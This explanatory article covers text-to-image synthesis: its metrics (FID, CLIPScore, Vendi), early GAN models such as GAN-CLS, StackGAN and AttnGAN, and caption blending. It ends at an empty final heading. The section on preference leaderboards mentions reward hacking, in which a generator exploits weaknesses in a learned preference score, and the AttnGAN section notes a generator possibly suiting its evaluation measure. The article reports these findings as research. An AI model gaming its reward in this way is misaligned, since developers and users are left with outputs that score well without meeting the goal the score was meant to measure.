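# Text-to-image synthesis: how written descriptions become images, and the capabilities and risks that followed

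## What does it take to make an image from a written description?

In text-to-image synthesis, a computer model generates a new image meant to match a user's written description, called a prompt. The first neural networks to do this, in 2015, made blurry pictures 32 pixels across. By 2022, images from the best systems were approaching the quality of photographs.

A written description fits many different images. "A small red bird" specifies the size and colour, but not the species, the pose, the light, or whether the bird sits on a branch or in snow. A text $t$ therefore defines a conditional distribution $p(x \mid t)$, which gives the probability of each possible image $x$ given that text. Generating an image means drawing one sample from this distribution. In *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) described the distribution as highly multimodal,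 meaning that it has many separate peaks, each of them a plausible picture. For example, a cardinal could plausibly face left or right, but averaging the two images would produce a red blur with a faint beak on each side.

This causes trouble for the simplest way of training a network, which is to give it a caption and penalise it for every pixel that differs from the matching photograph. If the penalty is the squared error, the best single output is the average of all the valid photographs, which is a blur. Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues (2015) compared several early generators in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention*, and the ones with a squared-error penalty produced images with a watercolour look. Captioning, the reverse task, also has many right answers, but Reed and colleagues pointed out that a network can write a caption one word at a time, predicting each word from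 the image and the words before it. That is a much better defined problem than producing thousands of pixels together.

### The parts every system shares

Every system learns from captioned images. Mansimov and colleagues used 82,783 training images, each with at least five captions, from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes that researchers still use for testing. Later collections contain hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs or more, mostly from the web.

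A network cannot compute with words directly, so a text encoder first turns the caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders from OpenAI, learns such embeddings from captioned images. In the version described in *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), one network encodes the caption, another encodes the image, and each outputs 512 numbers. Training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between an image and its own caption, and lowers it between mismatched pairs. "A small red bird" should end up near "a little crimson finch" and far from "a parked lorry". Some generators instead encode captions with a language model trained on text alone.

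The remaining ingredients are noise, which is a list of random numbers, and the image model itself. Writing $\varphi$ for the text encoder, $z$ for the noise and $G$ for the image model, the whole process is

$$\hat{x} = G(z, \varphi(t)).$$

A text encoder turns a description such as "a small red bird" into an embedding, which is the same every time. An image model combines this embedding with random noise to produce a picture of a bird. Fresh noise with the same embedding should produce a different bird. The embedding carries what the description specifies, so the noise has to account for everything else, such as the pose and the background.

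The image model is the part that has changed most. Before they used sentences, researchers described pictures to a network with attribute vectors, lists of traits such as beak shape and wing colour, which were precise but took expert knowledge to compile. The model that Mansimov and colleagues built, alignDRAW, took whole captions. It was a recurrent network, which runs repeatedly and uses its own earlier state as input. It drew an image in 32 steps, adding a patch at each step and giving some words of the caption more weight than others. It could draw a recognisable version of "A stop sign is flying in blue skies", and blue school buses although the school buses in its training captions were yellow, but an observer could not tell its cats from its dogs. Its images were also blurry, so the team sharpened them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against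 each other. In 2016 Reed's group used a GAN as the whole image model. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, later displaced GANs. Some systems now predict an image as a sequence of image tokens, codes for small parts of the picture, much as a language model predicts words.

### Measuring realism, agreement and variety

A good generator has to make images that look real, match the text, and differ from one another when the text leaves room. A program that returned random photographs would produce realistic, varied images that didn't match the text. A program that returned the same excellent image of a cardinal for every request for a red bird would fail only on variety. Researchers therefore need several measures, and all of the common ones can mislead.

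For realism the standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It compares two collections of images rather than two images. The procedure feeds the real images through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into object categories, and records 2,048 numbers for each image from a late layer. It then does the same with 50,000 generated images. Each collection now has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the numbers spread and vary together. Treating both collections as Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds, the distance between the real cloud $r$ and the generated cloud $g$ is

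$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. The covariance term also raises the score when a generator's images vary too little, so FID combines realism and variety in one number. Heusel and colleagues checked that FID rose steadily as they blurred, swirled or speckled real images.

The FID formula doesn't include the prompt. *Text-Free Learning of a Natural Language Interface for Pretrained Face Generators* (2022) gives evidence from face generators that a method can ignore the text and still get a low FID. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found that the Inception features used in FID are so close to object categories that matching the mix of categories in the real collection lowers FID substantially without improving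 any picture.

Image generators can now also get a better (lower) FID than real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real photographs held back from training in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A generator trained directly on the FID formula reached 0.72, although people can still easily tell generated images from real ones.

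FID can even get worse as images improve. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model from 2022 that anyone can download. The individual images improved according to ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences, but FID against COCO got worse. Two thirds of the increase in FID lay along one direction in the feature space, running from cluttered scenes towards simple pictures of a single subject. So FID was measuring a real difference from COCO in composition rather than picture quality. The choice of real images matters too. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that a widely dispersed reference collection can make FID worsen while the samples improve. A very high FID still indicates a problem, but a gap of a point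 or two between good generators is very weak evidence that one is better.

Agreement with the text has its own standard score, CLIPScore, which reuses the CLIP encoders. With $c$ the embedding of the text and $v$ the embedding of the image,

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0).$$

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions for a given image, and it worked well for that purpose. When one noun in a true caption was swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it scored the true caption higher 87% of the time. It is much weaker at judging how nouns and adjectives fit together. *DEPICT* (2026) describes scores of this kind as bag-of-words matchers, and *WeGenBench* (2026) reports that CLIPScore stays high when a generator swaps the colours of two subjects. An image of a blue bird on a red branch may therefore score nearly as high as one of the red bird on a blue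 branch that the user wanted. CLIPScore is close to useless on prompts that call for factual knowledge, where *KnowVis* (2026) found correlations with human judgements between −0.12 and 0.22 across three fields of knowledge.

Newer measures question a vision-language model, a language model that can also read images. VQAScore takes the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Others split the prompt into separate questions about objects, colours and positions. These measures handle detail better, but they are not conclusive. *JoLT* (2026) compared nine text-agreement measures on the same images, found strong correlations only between near-variants of the same method, and based its main claim on a study with human users instead.

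Another way to evaluate image models is to ask people which images they prefer. On Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, a visitor enters a prompt, sees images from two models and picks one. The votes are used to calculate Elo ratings, like those of chess players. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses around five million Arena vote pairs, covering more than 100 models, to train a model that predicts which image people will prefer. It notes that the resulting score does not explicitly check whether the image follows the prompt.

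People's preferences also depend on things other than quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when comparing two real photographs and even when told to judge only fidelity and quality. The researchers then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard, with less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones. The generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means winning two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. This small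 study of celebrity portraits doesn't show how far off a general leaderboard is. But most of the preference models the team tested had the same bias, and developers use such models for training as well as grading. That creates a risk of what *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking, in which a generator learns to exploit a score's weaknesses and does poorly at what the score was meant to measure.

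To measure variety, researchers generate several images from one prompt and compare them with each other. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) uses eight images per prompt, which makes 28 pairs, and averages the distance over the pairs. The distance comes from a network such as DreamSim, trained to reflect how similar two images look to people. An alternative is the Vendi score, which puts the similarities between $n$ images into a matrix $K$, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and computes

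$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The result can be interpreted as the effective number of different images. Eight copies of one bird score 1, and eight images with nothing in common score 8.

A variety score depends heavily on what counts as similar, and *The Vendi Score* (2022), which introduced one such measure, leaves that choice to the user. A general-purpose distance gives one figure for overall spread and cannot show whether images of birds differ in pose or only in lighting. *T-DIG* (2026) therefore measures variation along a named aspect. Scores can also change with the number of images, so *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which generates 40 per prompt, compares only results from samples of equal size. Broken images and images that ignore the prompt also differ from one another, so a variety score means little without a second score for how well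 the images match the prompt. It is also unclear how well any of these scores track what people see as variety. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) found that most earlier work on such metrics had never checked them against human judgement.

### The adversarial game and mode collapse

Variety was already a weak point of the GAN, the design behind the first convincing text-to-image results. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up a game between two networks and compared it to counterfeiters against police. The generator $G$ turns noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and puts out the probability that it came from the real data. They play

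$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where the first average runs over real images and the second over noise. Training adjusts $D$ to make the total large, by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0, and adjusts $G$ to make it small, by producing images that $D$ takes for real. No pixel-by-pixel comparison with a particular photograph enters into it, so the generator has no reason to produce the blurry average. A text-to-image GAN supplies the embedding of the caption to both networks.

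Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game reaches its optimum only when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and are therefore just as varied. $D$ can then do no better than output one half every time. Training can fail well before that point. They also warned in that paper that a generator trained too far ahead of its discriminator may turn many different noise values into the same image. In this failure, which researchers call mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of image, whatever the noise.

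Huang, Yu and Wang (2018), in *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets*, trace mode collapse to the original discriminator's judging images one at a time. If the training data are handwritten digits, a generator that draws only perfect 3s can pass, because each image is realistic on its own, even though the other nine digits are missing. Collapse can also happen inside a category, when the generator draws all ten digits but each in only one handwriting. Similarly, a text-to-image system might produce a red bird for "red bird" and a blue one for "blue bird", but always the same red bird on the same twig. A user who asked only once would not notice. One early remedy lets the discriminator compare each image with others in its batch to detect near-duplicates, though Huang and colleagues note that its success depends largely on which features the comparison uses.

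## How did the first adversarial model draw birds and flowers from sentences?

In 2016, Reed and colleagues published a model with a text encoder, a generator and a discriminator. They trained the text encoder first, mainly to speed up experiments with the other two networks, and then trained those two against each other.

### Turning a caption into numbers

The captions and the encoder both came from a companion project, *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, in which Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) wanted a computer to recognise a species in a photograph using only written descriptions of it. They hired online workers to write ten one-sentence captions for each image in two existing collections, which held 11,788 bird photographs in 200 classes and 8,189 flower photographs in 102 classes. The image generator used five of the ten captions. Workers had to describe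 visual appearance in at least ten words and leave out the name of the species, the background and anything the bird was doing. A typical caption is "this small bird has a short, pointy orange beak and white belly". Because the captions omit background and pose, the generator has to produce these from its random noise input.

The encoder reads up to 201 characters of a caption. Processing the text character by character helps it handle typing errors and rare words. Convolutional layers slide small filters along the text to detect short patterns of letters, and shorten the sequence to eight steps. A recurrent network processes those steps in order, and the average of its internal states is the embedding $\varphi(t)$, a list of 1,024 numbers.

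To tie these numbers to what things look like, the team used GoogLeNet, a network that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. It turns an image $v$ into its own list of 1,024 numbers, $\theta(v)$. The compatibility of an image and a caption is the inner product of the two lists,

$$F(v, t) = \theta(v)^{\top} \varphi(t),$$

which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. GoogLeNet stays fixed, and training adjusts only the text encoder. The encoder incurs a penalty unless a caption scores higher with its own image than it does, on average, with the images of any other class, and by a fixed margin. The same rule applies in the other direction, from an image to the captions of other classes. A caption about a cardinal therefore has to end up with numbers that fit cardinals better than they fit blue jays.

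The team tested the encoder on 50 bird classes that it had not seen in training. Given a photograph, the system chose the class whose captions fitted best. It was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% using the expert-made attribute vectors that researchers had relied on before, and 2% for guessing. An encoder that read whole words instead of characters did slightly better, at 56.8%, but the team kept the character version for the image generator because it tolerated typing errors and large vocabularies.

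### From 228 numbers to a picture

The generator first compresses the 1,024-number embedding to 128 numbers and joins them to 100 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. These 228 numbers pass through a series of layers that turn them into a small grid and enlarge it step by step. The output is a 64-by-64-pixel image with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total. The generator produces it in a single pass through the network.

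The discriminator works in the opposite direction, with layers that shrink an image to a 4 by 4 grid of cells. A separate layer compresses the caption's embedding to 128 numbers, and the discriminator copies these into all 16 cells alongside the image features. The last layers combine everything into one score between 0 and 1.

### Telling a bad image from a wrong one

In the basic version of this game, the discriminator is trained on real photographs paired with their own captions and generated images paired with the captions that produced them. A generated image may not look like a bird at all, or it may be a convincing blue bird when the caption describes a red one. The discriminator gets the same label, "fake", for both errors. No training pair isolates the second error, because every real photograph comes with a caption that fits.

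This problem is worst early in training, when generated images are so crude that the discriminator can reject them without using the caption. The generator then gets no feedback on whether its images match the text.

Reed's group added a third kind of pair, a real photograph with a caption that belongs to a different image, and labelled it as fake. Nothing is wrong with the photograph, so the discriminator can only get this pair right by comparing it with the words. They called the method GAN-CLS, and its discriminator matching-aware. Write $s_r$ for the score of a real image with the right caption, $s_w$ for a real image with the wrong caption, and $s_f$ for a generated image with the caption it was meant to illustrate. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise

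$$\mathcal{L}_D = \log(s_r) + \frac{\log(1 - s_w) + \log(1 - s_f)}{2}.$$

Halving the last two terms gives the two kinds of fake pair together the same weight as the real pairs. None of the logarithms can be greater than 0, so the best possible value is 0, which the discriminator would reach by scoring every pair perfectly.

Suppose that the discriminator has become fairly good at spotting generated images but still pays little attention to captions. It gives the right pair 0.9, the mismatched pair 0.6 and the generated image 0.3. Then

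$$\mathcal{L}_D = \log 0.9 + \frac{\log 0.4 + \log 0.7}{2} \approx -0.74.$$

Most of the shortfall comes from the mismatched pair. If the discriminator learns to score that pair 0.1 and nothing else changes, $\mathcal{L}_D$ rises to about $-0.34$. The generator can then no longer get a high score with a realistic bird of the wrong colour.

(Anyone implementing the method should watch the signs. The published algorithm prints the discriminator's update as a subtraction, which, taken literally, would lower $\mathcal{L}_D$. Cha, Gwon and Kung (2017), in *Adversarial Nets with Perceptual Losses for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, wrote the same expression with minus signs in front, so that lowering it has the intended effect.)

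Training then adjusts the generator to raise $\log(s_f)$, rather than to lower $\log(1 - s_f)$ as in the original GAN objective. Both push $s_f$ upwards, but raising $\log(s_f)$ gives the generator a much stronger signal when the discriminator rejects an image with near certainty, as it usually does at the start. At $s_f = 0.01$, the slope of $\log(s_f)$ is 100, while the slope of $\log(1 - s_f)$ is about 1 in size. Training alternates between the two networks, on batches of 64 images, for 600 passes through the data.

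The 2016 paper evaluated the effect of the mismatched captions by visual inspection. Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* by adding components one at a time to a much more modern GAN. Pairing real images with wrong captions, as in the 2016 paper, raised the average CLIP similarity between image and text from 0.235 to 0.250, but worsened FID, a measure of realism on which lower is better, from 23.87 to 27.29. When they also paired generated images with wrong captions, similarity rose to 0.254 and FID improved to 21.66.

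The method has a weakness in how it picks the wrong captions. In *Adversarial Learning of Semantic Relevance in Text to Image Synthesis*, Cha, Gwon and Kung (2019) pointed out that a caption from another class may still describe the image accurately. Many flowers have white petals and a yellow centre, for example, and in such cases the discriminator learns to reject a correct pair. They instead choose mismatches by the distance between caption embeddings, starting with obvious ones and gradually moving to close ones. They report that this produces more varied flower images, but that starting with the closest mismatches can cause mode collapse.

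### Species outside the training set

With so few photographs, a generator might memorise them, so Reed's group split the data by class. The model trained on 150 classes of birds and 82 of flowers, and the test captions described the remaining 50 and 20. Bodnar (2018), in *Text to Image Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, counts 8,855 training images of birds and 7,034 of flowers, which random cropping and mirroring supplemented with variations. To draw an unseen species, the model has to recombine colours and body parts that it learned from other species.

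The full model, which also trained on blends of two captions, drew plausible birds that usually matched all or part of the text. The paper's evidence is mostly a selection of pictures, but Cha and colleagues later ran a rough check. They generated 1,500 bird images from three captions and 1,500 flower images from three more, then ran them all through an object classifier. It recognised 66% of the flowers as flowers and 76% of the birds as birds of some kind, so about a quarter of the birds were malformed enough to be classified as something else. The check used only six captions and did not measure whether the colours were right.

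Scenes with several objects were much harder. The group trained GAN-CLS on COCO, the collection of everyday scenes, with the same architecture and settings. The images were sharp, and different noise gave different pictures for the same caption. The pictures looked encouraging from a distance, but most scenes were incoherent up close, and the players in the baseball pictures were "human-like blobs" without clear limbs. When a single word in the caption changed, the model's images also reflected the change less clearly than those of alignDRAW, the 2015 system whose images were blurrier.

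### More pixels, and attention to single words

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *StackGAN*, tried to get larger images by simply adding more enlarging layers to the generator, but the results were nonsensical. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, and the more pixels there are, the less likely the generator's early images are to fall near that part. The discriminator can then easily reject them all, so the generator learns little about how to improve.

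StackGAN generates an image in two stages. The first takes the caption and noise and makes a 64 by 64 pixel image with rough shapes and basic colours. The second takes that image and the caption and produces a 256 by 256 version. It adds no new noise, on the assumption that the small image already contains the necessary randomness, although both stages vary the caption's embedding slightly at random. Both stages use the matching-aware discriminator. Because the second stage reads the caption again, it can correct mistakes from the first. In one case, it changed a bird's blue crown to the reddish brown in the caption. Most failures happened when the first stage had not produced a plausible shape. A follow-up, *StackGAN++* (2017), used more stages and trained them jointly, which made training more stable.

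These models all squeeze the caption into one embedding for the whole sentence, and details such as "short beak" can get lost in it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *AttnGAN*, kept a separate list of numbers for every word as well. The first stage still works from the whole sentence. In the later stages, each region $j$ of the image has a feature list $h_j$, which the network compares with the list $e_i$ for each word, and the region receives a weighted mixture of the words:

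$$c_j = \sum_i \beta_{j,i}\, e_i, \qquad \beta_{j,i} = \frac{\exp(h_j^{\top} e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(h_j^{\top} e_k)}.$$

The weights $\beta_{j,i}$ for one region add up to 1. A region around the head may give most of its weight to "beak" and very little to "wings", and the next stage redraws the region using that mixture of words. AttnGAN also has a training term from a separate network that compares single words with 289 regions of the finished image. This term penalises the generator when the image fits other captions in the batch better than its own.

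Both teams reported the Inception score, an older measure than FID. A classifier assigns each generated image $x$ a set of class probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, and the score compares these with the average $p(y)$ over all the images:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the images together cover many classes. Zhang's team adapted the classifier separately to birds and to flowers, so the scores below can be compared only within a column.

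| Model | Birds | Flowers | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model, Reed and colleagues | 2.88 | 2.66 | 7.88 |
| StackGAN, Zhang and colleagues | 3.70 | 3.20 | 8.45 |
| AttnGAN, Xu and colleagues | 4.36 | not reported | 25.89 |

Ten people also ranked bird images from three systems, giving StackGAN an average rank of 1.37 and the 2016 model 2.81. Removing the caption from the second stage lowered StackGAN's bird score from 3.70 to 3.45, so using the caption again at that stage seems to help.

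AttnGAN's large gain on COCO calls for more caution, because its extra training term uses features from Inception-v3 and the Inception score also comes from an Inception network. The generator may have partly learned to suit the measure. The same problem affects the team's test of text agreement, in which encoders had to match a generated bird image to its own caption out of 100. The extra term raised the success rate from 10% to 59% in a two-stage version of the model, but the training term relied on the same encoders. Xu and colleagues also show birds that are sharp and detailed but have several heads. The Inception score doesn't measure whether an image matches its caption, and Dhariwal and Nichol note in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) that it doesn't reward variety within a class either.

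### How GANs lost the lead

Later GANs simplified the design. DF-GAN, for example, replaced the stack of generators with a single one, as the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes. But researchers were still training on thousands of bird images or about 80,000 COCO scenes. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) asked whether the size of the data and the model was what limited results. Their system, OpenAI's DALL·E, had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 250 million image-caption pairs from the internet. It predicted image tokens in sequence and had no discriminator.

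On COCO captions, which DALL·E had not trained on, human judges found its images more realistic than DF-GAN's in 90% of votes and a better match for the caption in 93%. It helped that DALL·E made 512 candidates for each caption and a separate model chose the best match. On the bird collection, which the GANs specialized in, DALL·E's FID was nearly 40 points worse than that of the best earlier model. But DALL·E was clearly the better system for users who wanted pictures of any subject.

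GANs were hard to scale up in the same way. In a GAN, each network's target changes as the other learns, whereas a diffusion model has a fixed target. Dhariwal and Nichol describe GAN training that collapses unless researchers choose the settings carefully. In their experiments on ImageNet, diffusion models beat the best GANs on FID and covered more of the variety in the real photographs. These models generated images from category labels rather than sentences, but text-to-image developers soon adopted diffusion too.

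Efficiency was not the reason for the switch. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that one GAN matched a diffusion model with about a quarter of the parameters. With GigaGAN, Kang and colleagues tested whether the barrier to scaling GANs was fundamental. Making an existing GAN 5.7 times larger worsened its FID from 29.91 to 34.07. After many changes to the architecture and training, the team stably trained a one-billion-parameter version on web-scale data. It made a 512-pixel image in 0.13 seconds, against 2.9 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had a slightly better FID, 9.09 against 9.62. It also beat DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 diffusion model, on FID, but the team acknowledged that DALL·E 2's images looked more realistic and followed the prompt more closely.

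## What does blending captions during training do, and does it keep images varied?

Besides using mismatched captions to train their 2016 model, Reed's group blended the embeddings of two captions and trained the generator to make a convincing image for the blend. They called this method GAN-INT, short for interpolation, and the full model with both methods GAN-INT-CLS. Blending visibly improved the images of birds. There is little evidence that it made the images more varied, and later researchers found more direct ways to increase variety.

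### Halfway between two captions

A small set of captions covers the space of possible descriptions thinly, so a new prompt will usually fall in a gap between the embeddings the generator has trained on, where the generator may produce nonsense. Reed and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that a point between two embeddings learned by a deep network also tends to correspond to something realistic. The generator can therefore train on these points as if they were the embeddings of real captions.

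For two captions $t_1$ and $t_2$, the blend is

$$\bar{h} = \beta\,\varphi(t_1) + (1-\beta)\,\varphi(t_2),$$

and the generator gets an additional loss term, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t_1, t_2, z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z, \bar{h}), \bar{h})\big)\big].$$

The published formula leaves the discriminator's text input implicit. The term shrinks as the discriminator's score rises, so the generator has to make an image that passes for a real photograph matching the blend. The team found that $\beta = 0.5$, which puts every blend halfway between its two captions, worked well. Blending captions that described different species caused no problems, which the team attributed to birds being similar enough to other birds, and flowers to other flowers.

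Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for red and one for blue. "Red bird" would be $(1, 0)$, "blue bird" would be $(0, 1)$, and their midpoint would be $(0.5, 0.5)$. The loss term doesn't specify what a bird at the midpoint looks like. The discriminator might accept a purple bird or a blue bird with a red breast. It should reject the average of two photographs, a faint red bird laid over a faint blue one, because that doesn't look real. But the generator could draw the same purple bird every time, because the loss term scores each image separately and doesn't compare images generated from different noise.

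The appeal of the method is that blends are free. The 8,855 training photographs of birds, with five captions each, give 44,275 captions. These form

$$\frac{44{,}275 \times 44{,}274}{2} \approx 980 \text{ million}$$

pairs, and nobody has to write a new caption for any of them. A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked how many blends the training really used. If it drew one blend per photograph on each of its 600 passes through the data, the total would be about 5.3 million, or roughly 0.5% of the possible pairs. The blends also contain no new information about what birds look like, since the photographs are still the same 8,855.

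### Four versions, compared by eye

To see what each technique contributed, the team compared a plain GAN, GAN-CLS (mismatched captions only), GAN-INT (blended captions only) and GAN-INT-CLS (both) on captions of species outside the training set. On birds, the plain GAN and GAN-CLS got some of the colours right, but their images didn't look real. GAN-INT and GAN-INT-CLS drew plausible birds.

On flowers, all four versions produced plausible images that matched the caption. The plain GAN varied flower shape the most, drawing very different petal types when the caption didn't specify one. The other three versions tended to stay closer to one kind of flower. One of them, GAN-CLS, doesn't blend captions, so blending can't be the only cause of the narrower range. Reed and colleagues speculated that flowers are easier to generate than birds because bird species share a more regular body structure,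 which makes a fake bird easier for the discriminator to spot.

The researchers compared the four versions by eye, using small panels of pictures. The StackGAN team later calculated Inception scores, but GAN-INT-CLS was the only one of the four they scored. One ICML reviewer thought that blending seemed crucial but that the benefit of mismatched captions wasn't obvious. Another found it "a little suspicious" that the plain GAN did so badly on birds, producing identical results. If the plain GAN had collapsed in that training run, the comparison would make blending look better than it is.

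The four-way comparison can't show why blending works. No photograph exists for a blend, so the discriminator never sees a real image paired with one. Reed and colleagues argued that the discriminator can still give useful feedback because it has learned to judge whether an image and a text match. But it learns this mainly from mismatched captions, and GAN-INT produced good bird images without being trained on them. Its discriminator may still have learned enough about matching from ordinary training pairs. Or matching may matter less than the team supposed, and blending may help mostly by making the generator produce realistic images for many more inputs.

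### Does the noise control pose and background?

Reed and colleagues used "content" for the bird's own features and "style" for everything the captions don't describe and the noise determines, such as pose and background. They tested how well each generator separated content from style.

They first trained another network, a style encoder $S$, to work backwards from a generated image to the noise that produced it, by minimising

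$$\mathbb{E}_{t,z}\,\lVert z - S(G(z, \varphi(t))) \rVert^2.$$

They then sorted bird photographs into 100 groups by pose, using the positions of six points such as the beak and tail, and separately into 100 groups by background colour. If the noise controls pose, then $S$ should give more similar outputs for two photographs from the same pose group than for two from different groups.

The team plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the share of same-style pairs above each similarity threshold against the share of different-style pairs above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a random same-style pair is more similar than a random different-style pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two generators trained with caption blending scored highest on both pose and background. As expected, similarity between caption embeddings did not help distinguish same-style pairs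 from different-style pairs.

This let the full model copy the style of a photograph. The style encoder estimated the noise from a photograph, and the generator combined it with a new caption. The resulting bird had the colours from the caption and the pose from the photograph, and in several cases sat on the same tree branch.

Two further demonstrations varied one input at a time. Moving gradually from one caption's embedding to another's with the noise fixed turned a blue bird red without changing its pose or background. Moving between two noise inputs with the caption fixed changed the style smoothly and kept the bird's features. The first result is less surprising because the model had trained on blended captions like these. But *StackGAN* reports equally gradual colour changes from a model trained without the blending term.

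The evidence for plausibility is therefore good for birds, though informal, and there is none for flowers. Evidence on control is stronger because the ROC test is a measurement, while evidence on variety is weak and mixed. The style test rules out total collapse, since no encoder could recover the noise from identical images. But a generator could link noise to pose reliably and still produce only a few poses.

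### Other ways to fill the gaps

Mixup, a method for training classifiers, also blends pairs of training examples, but it blends the correct answers too. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are images, $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". This reduced the error of one standard classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200 passes through the data.

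Blending the labels was essential. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, the team tried each method with two settings of another regulariser. At the better setting for each, the error was 4.24% with both images and labels blended, 5.17% with only images blended, and 5.18% with no blending. GAN-INT has no blended target and relies on the discriminator instead. The tasks differ, but the CIFAR-10 result is a reason to doubt that blended inputs are useful by themselves. The mixup team also proposed a GAN version, in which the discriminator estimates the proportions of real and generated data in a blend. They tested it only on two toy datasets, and they aimed to make training stable rather than to increase variety.

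Mixup also changes what a model learns. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example where a label is correct a quarter of the time for one input and three quarters of the time for another. Ordinary training reproduces those frequencies exactly, but mixup training doesn't. By analogy, a generator trained on blended captions may not produce the same distribution of images as one trained only on real captions.

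Another approach is to write more captions. In *I2T2I*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had a captioning network produce new descriptions of the COCO photographs throughout training, choosing each word at random from the three most likely. "A man riding a surf board on a wave" might become "a surfer riding a large wave in the ocean". Unlike a blended caption, each new caption comes with a real photograph, so the discriminator has a real image-caption pair to learn from. Some captions are wrong, though, such as "five birds" for a picture of four. Again judging by eye, the team found that people, buses and bathrooms looked better than with GAN-CLS.

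StackGAN, the two-stage model from late 2016, instead fills in the area around each caption, with a method called conditioning augmentation. One layer turns the caption's embedding into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each of 128 numbers, and the generator receives a random sample,

$$\hat{c} = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists number by number. Left alone, training could shrink $\sigma$ to zero and remove the randomness. The generator's loss therefore includes a penalty for straying from a standard normal distribution, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

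$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\right).$$

For a single number with $\mu = 0$, the penalty is 0 at $\sigma = 1$ and about 1.8 at $\sigma = 0.1$. The penalty also pulls every $\mu$ towards 0. If it were too strong, it would erase the differences between captions, so training has to balance it against keeping them distinct.

On birds, removing conditioning augmentation lowered the full model's Inception score from 3.70 to 3.31. For a single-stage generator at 256 by 256 pixels, the score fell from 3.02 to 2.48, and each caption produced the same nonsensical image whatever the noise. With the augmentation, StackGAN generated birds in different poses even when the researchers held the noise fixed. This is better evidence on variety than there is for GAN-INT, but the variation came from the randomised caption rather than the noise.

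### Making the noise count

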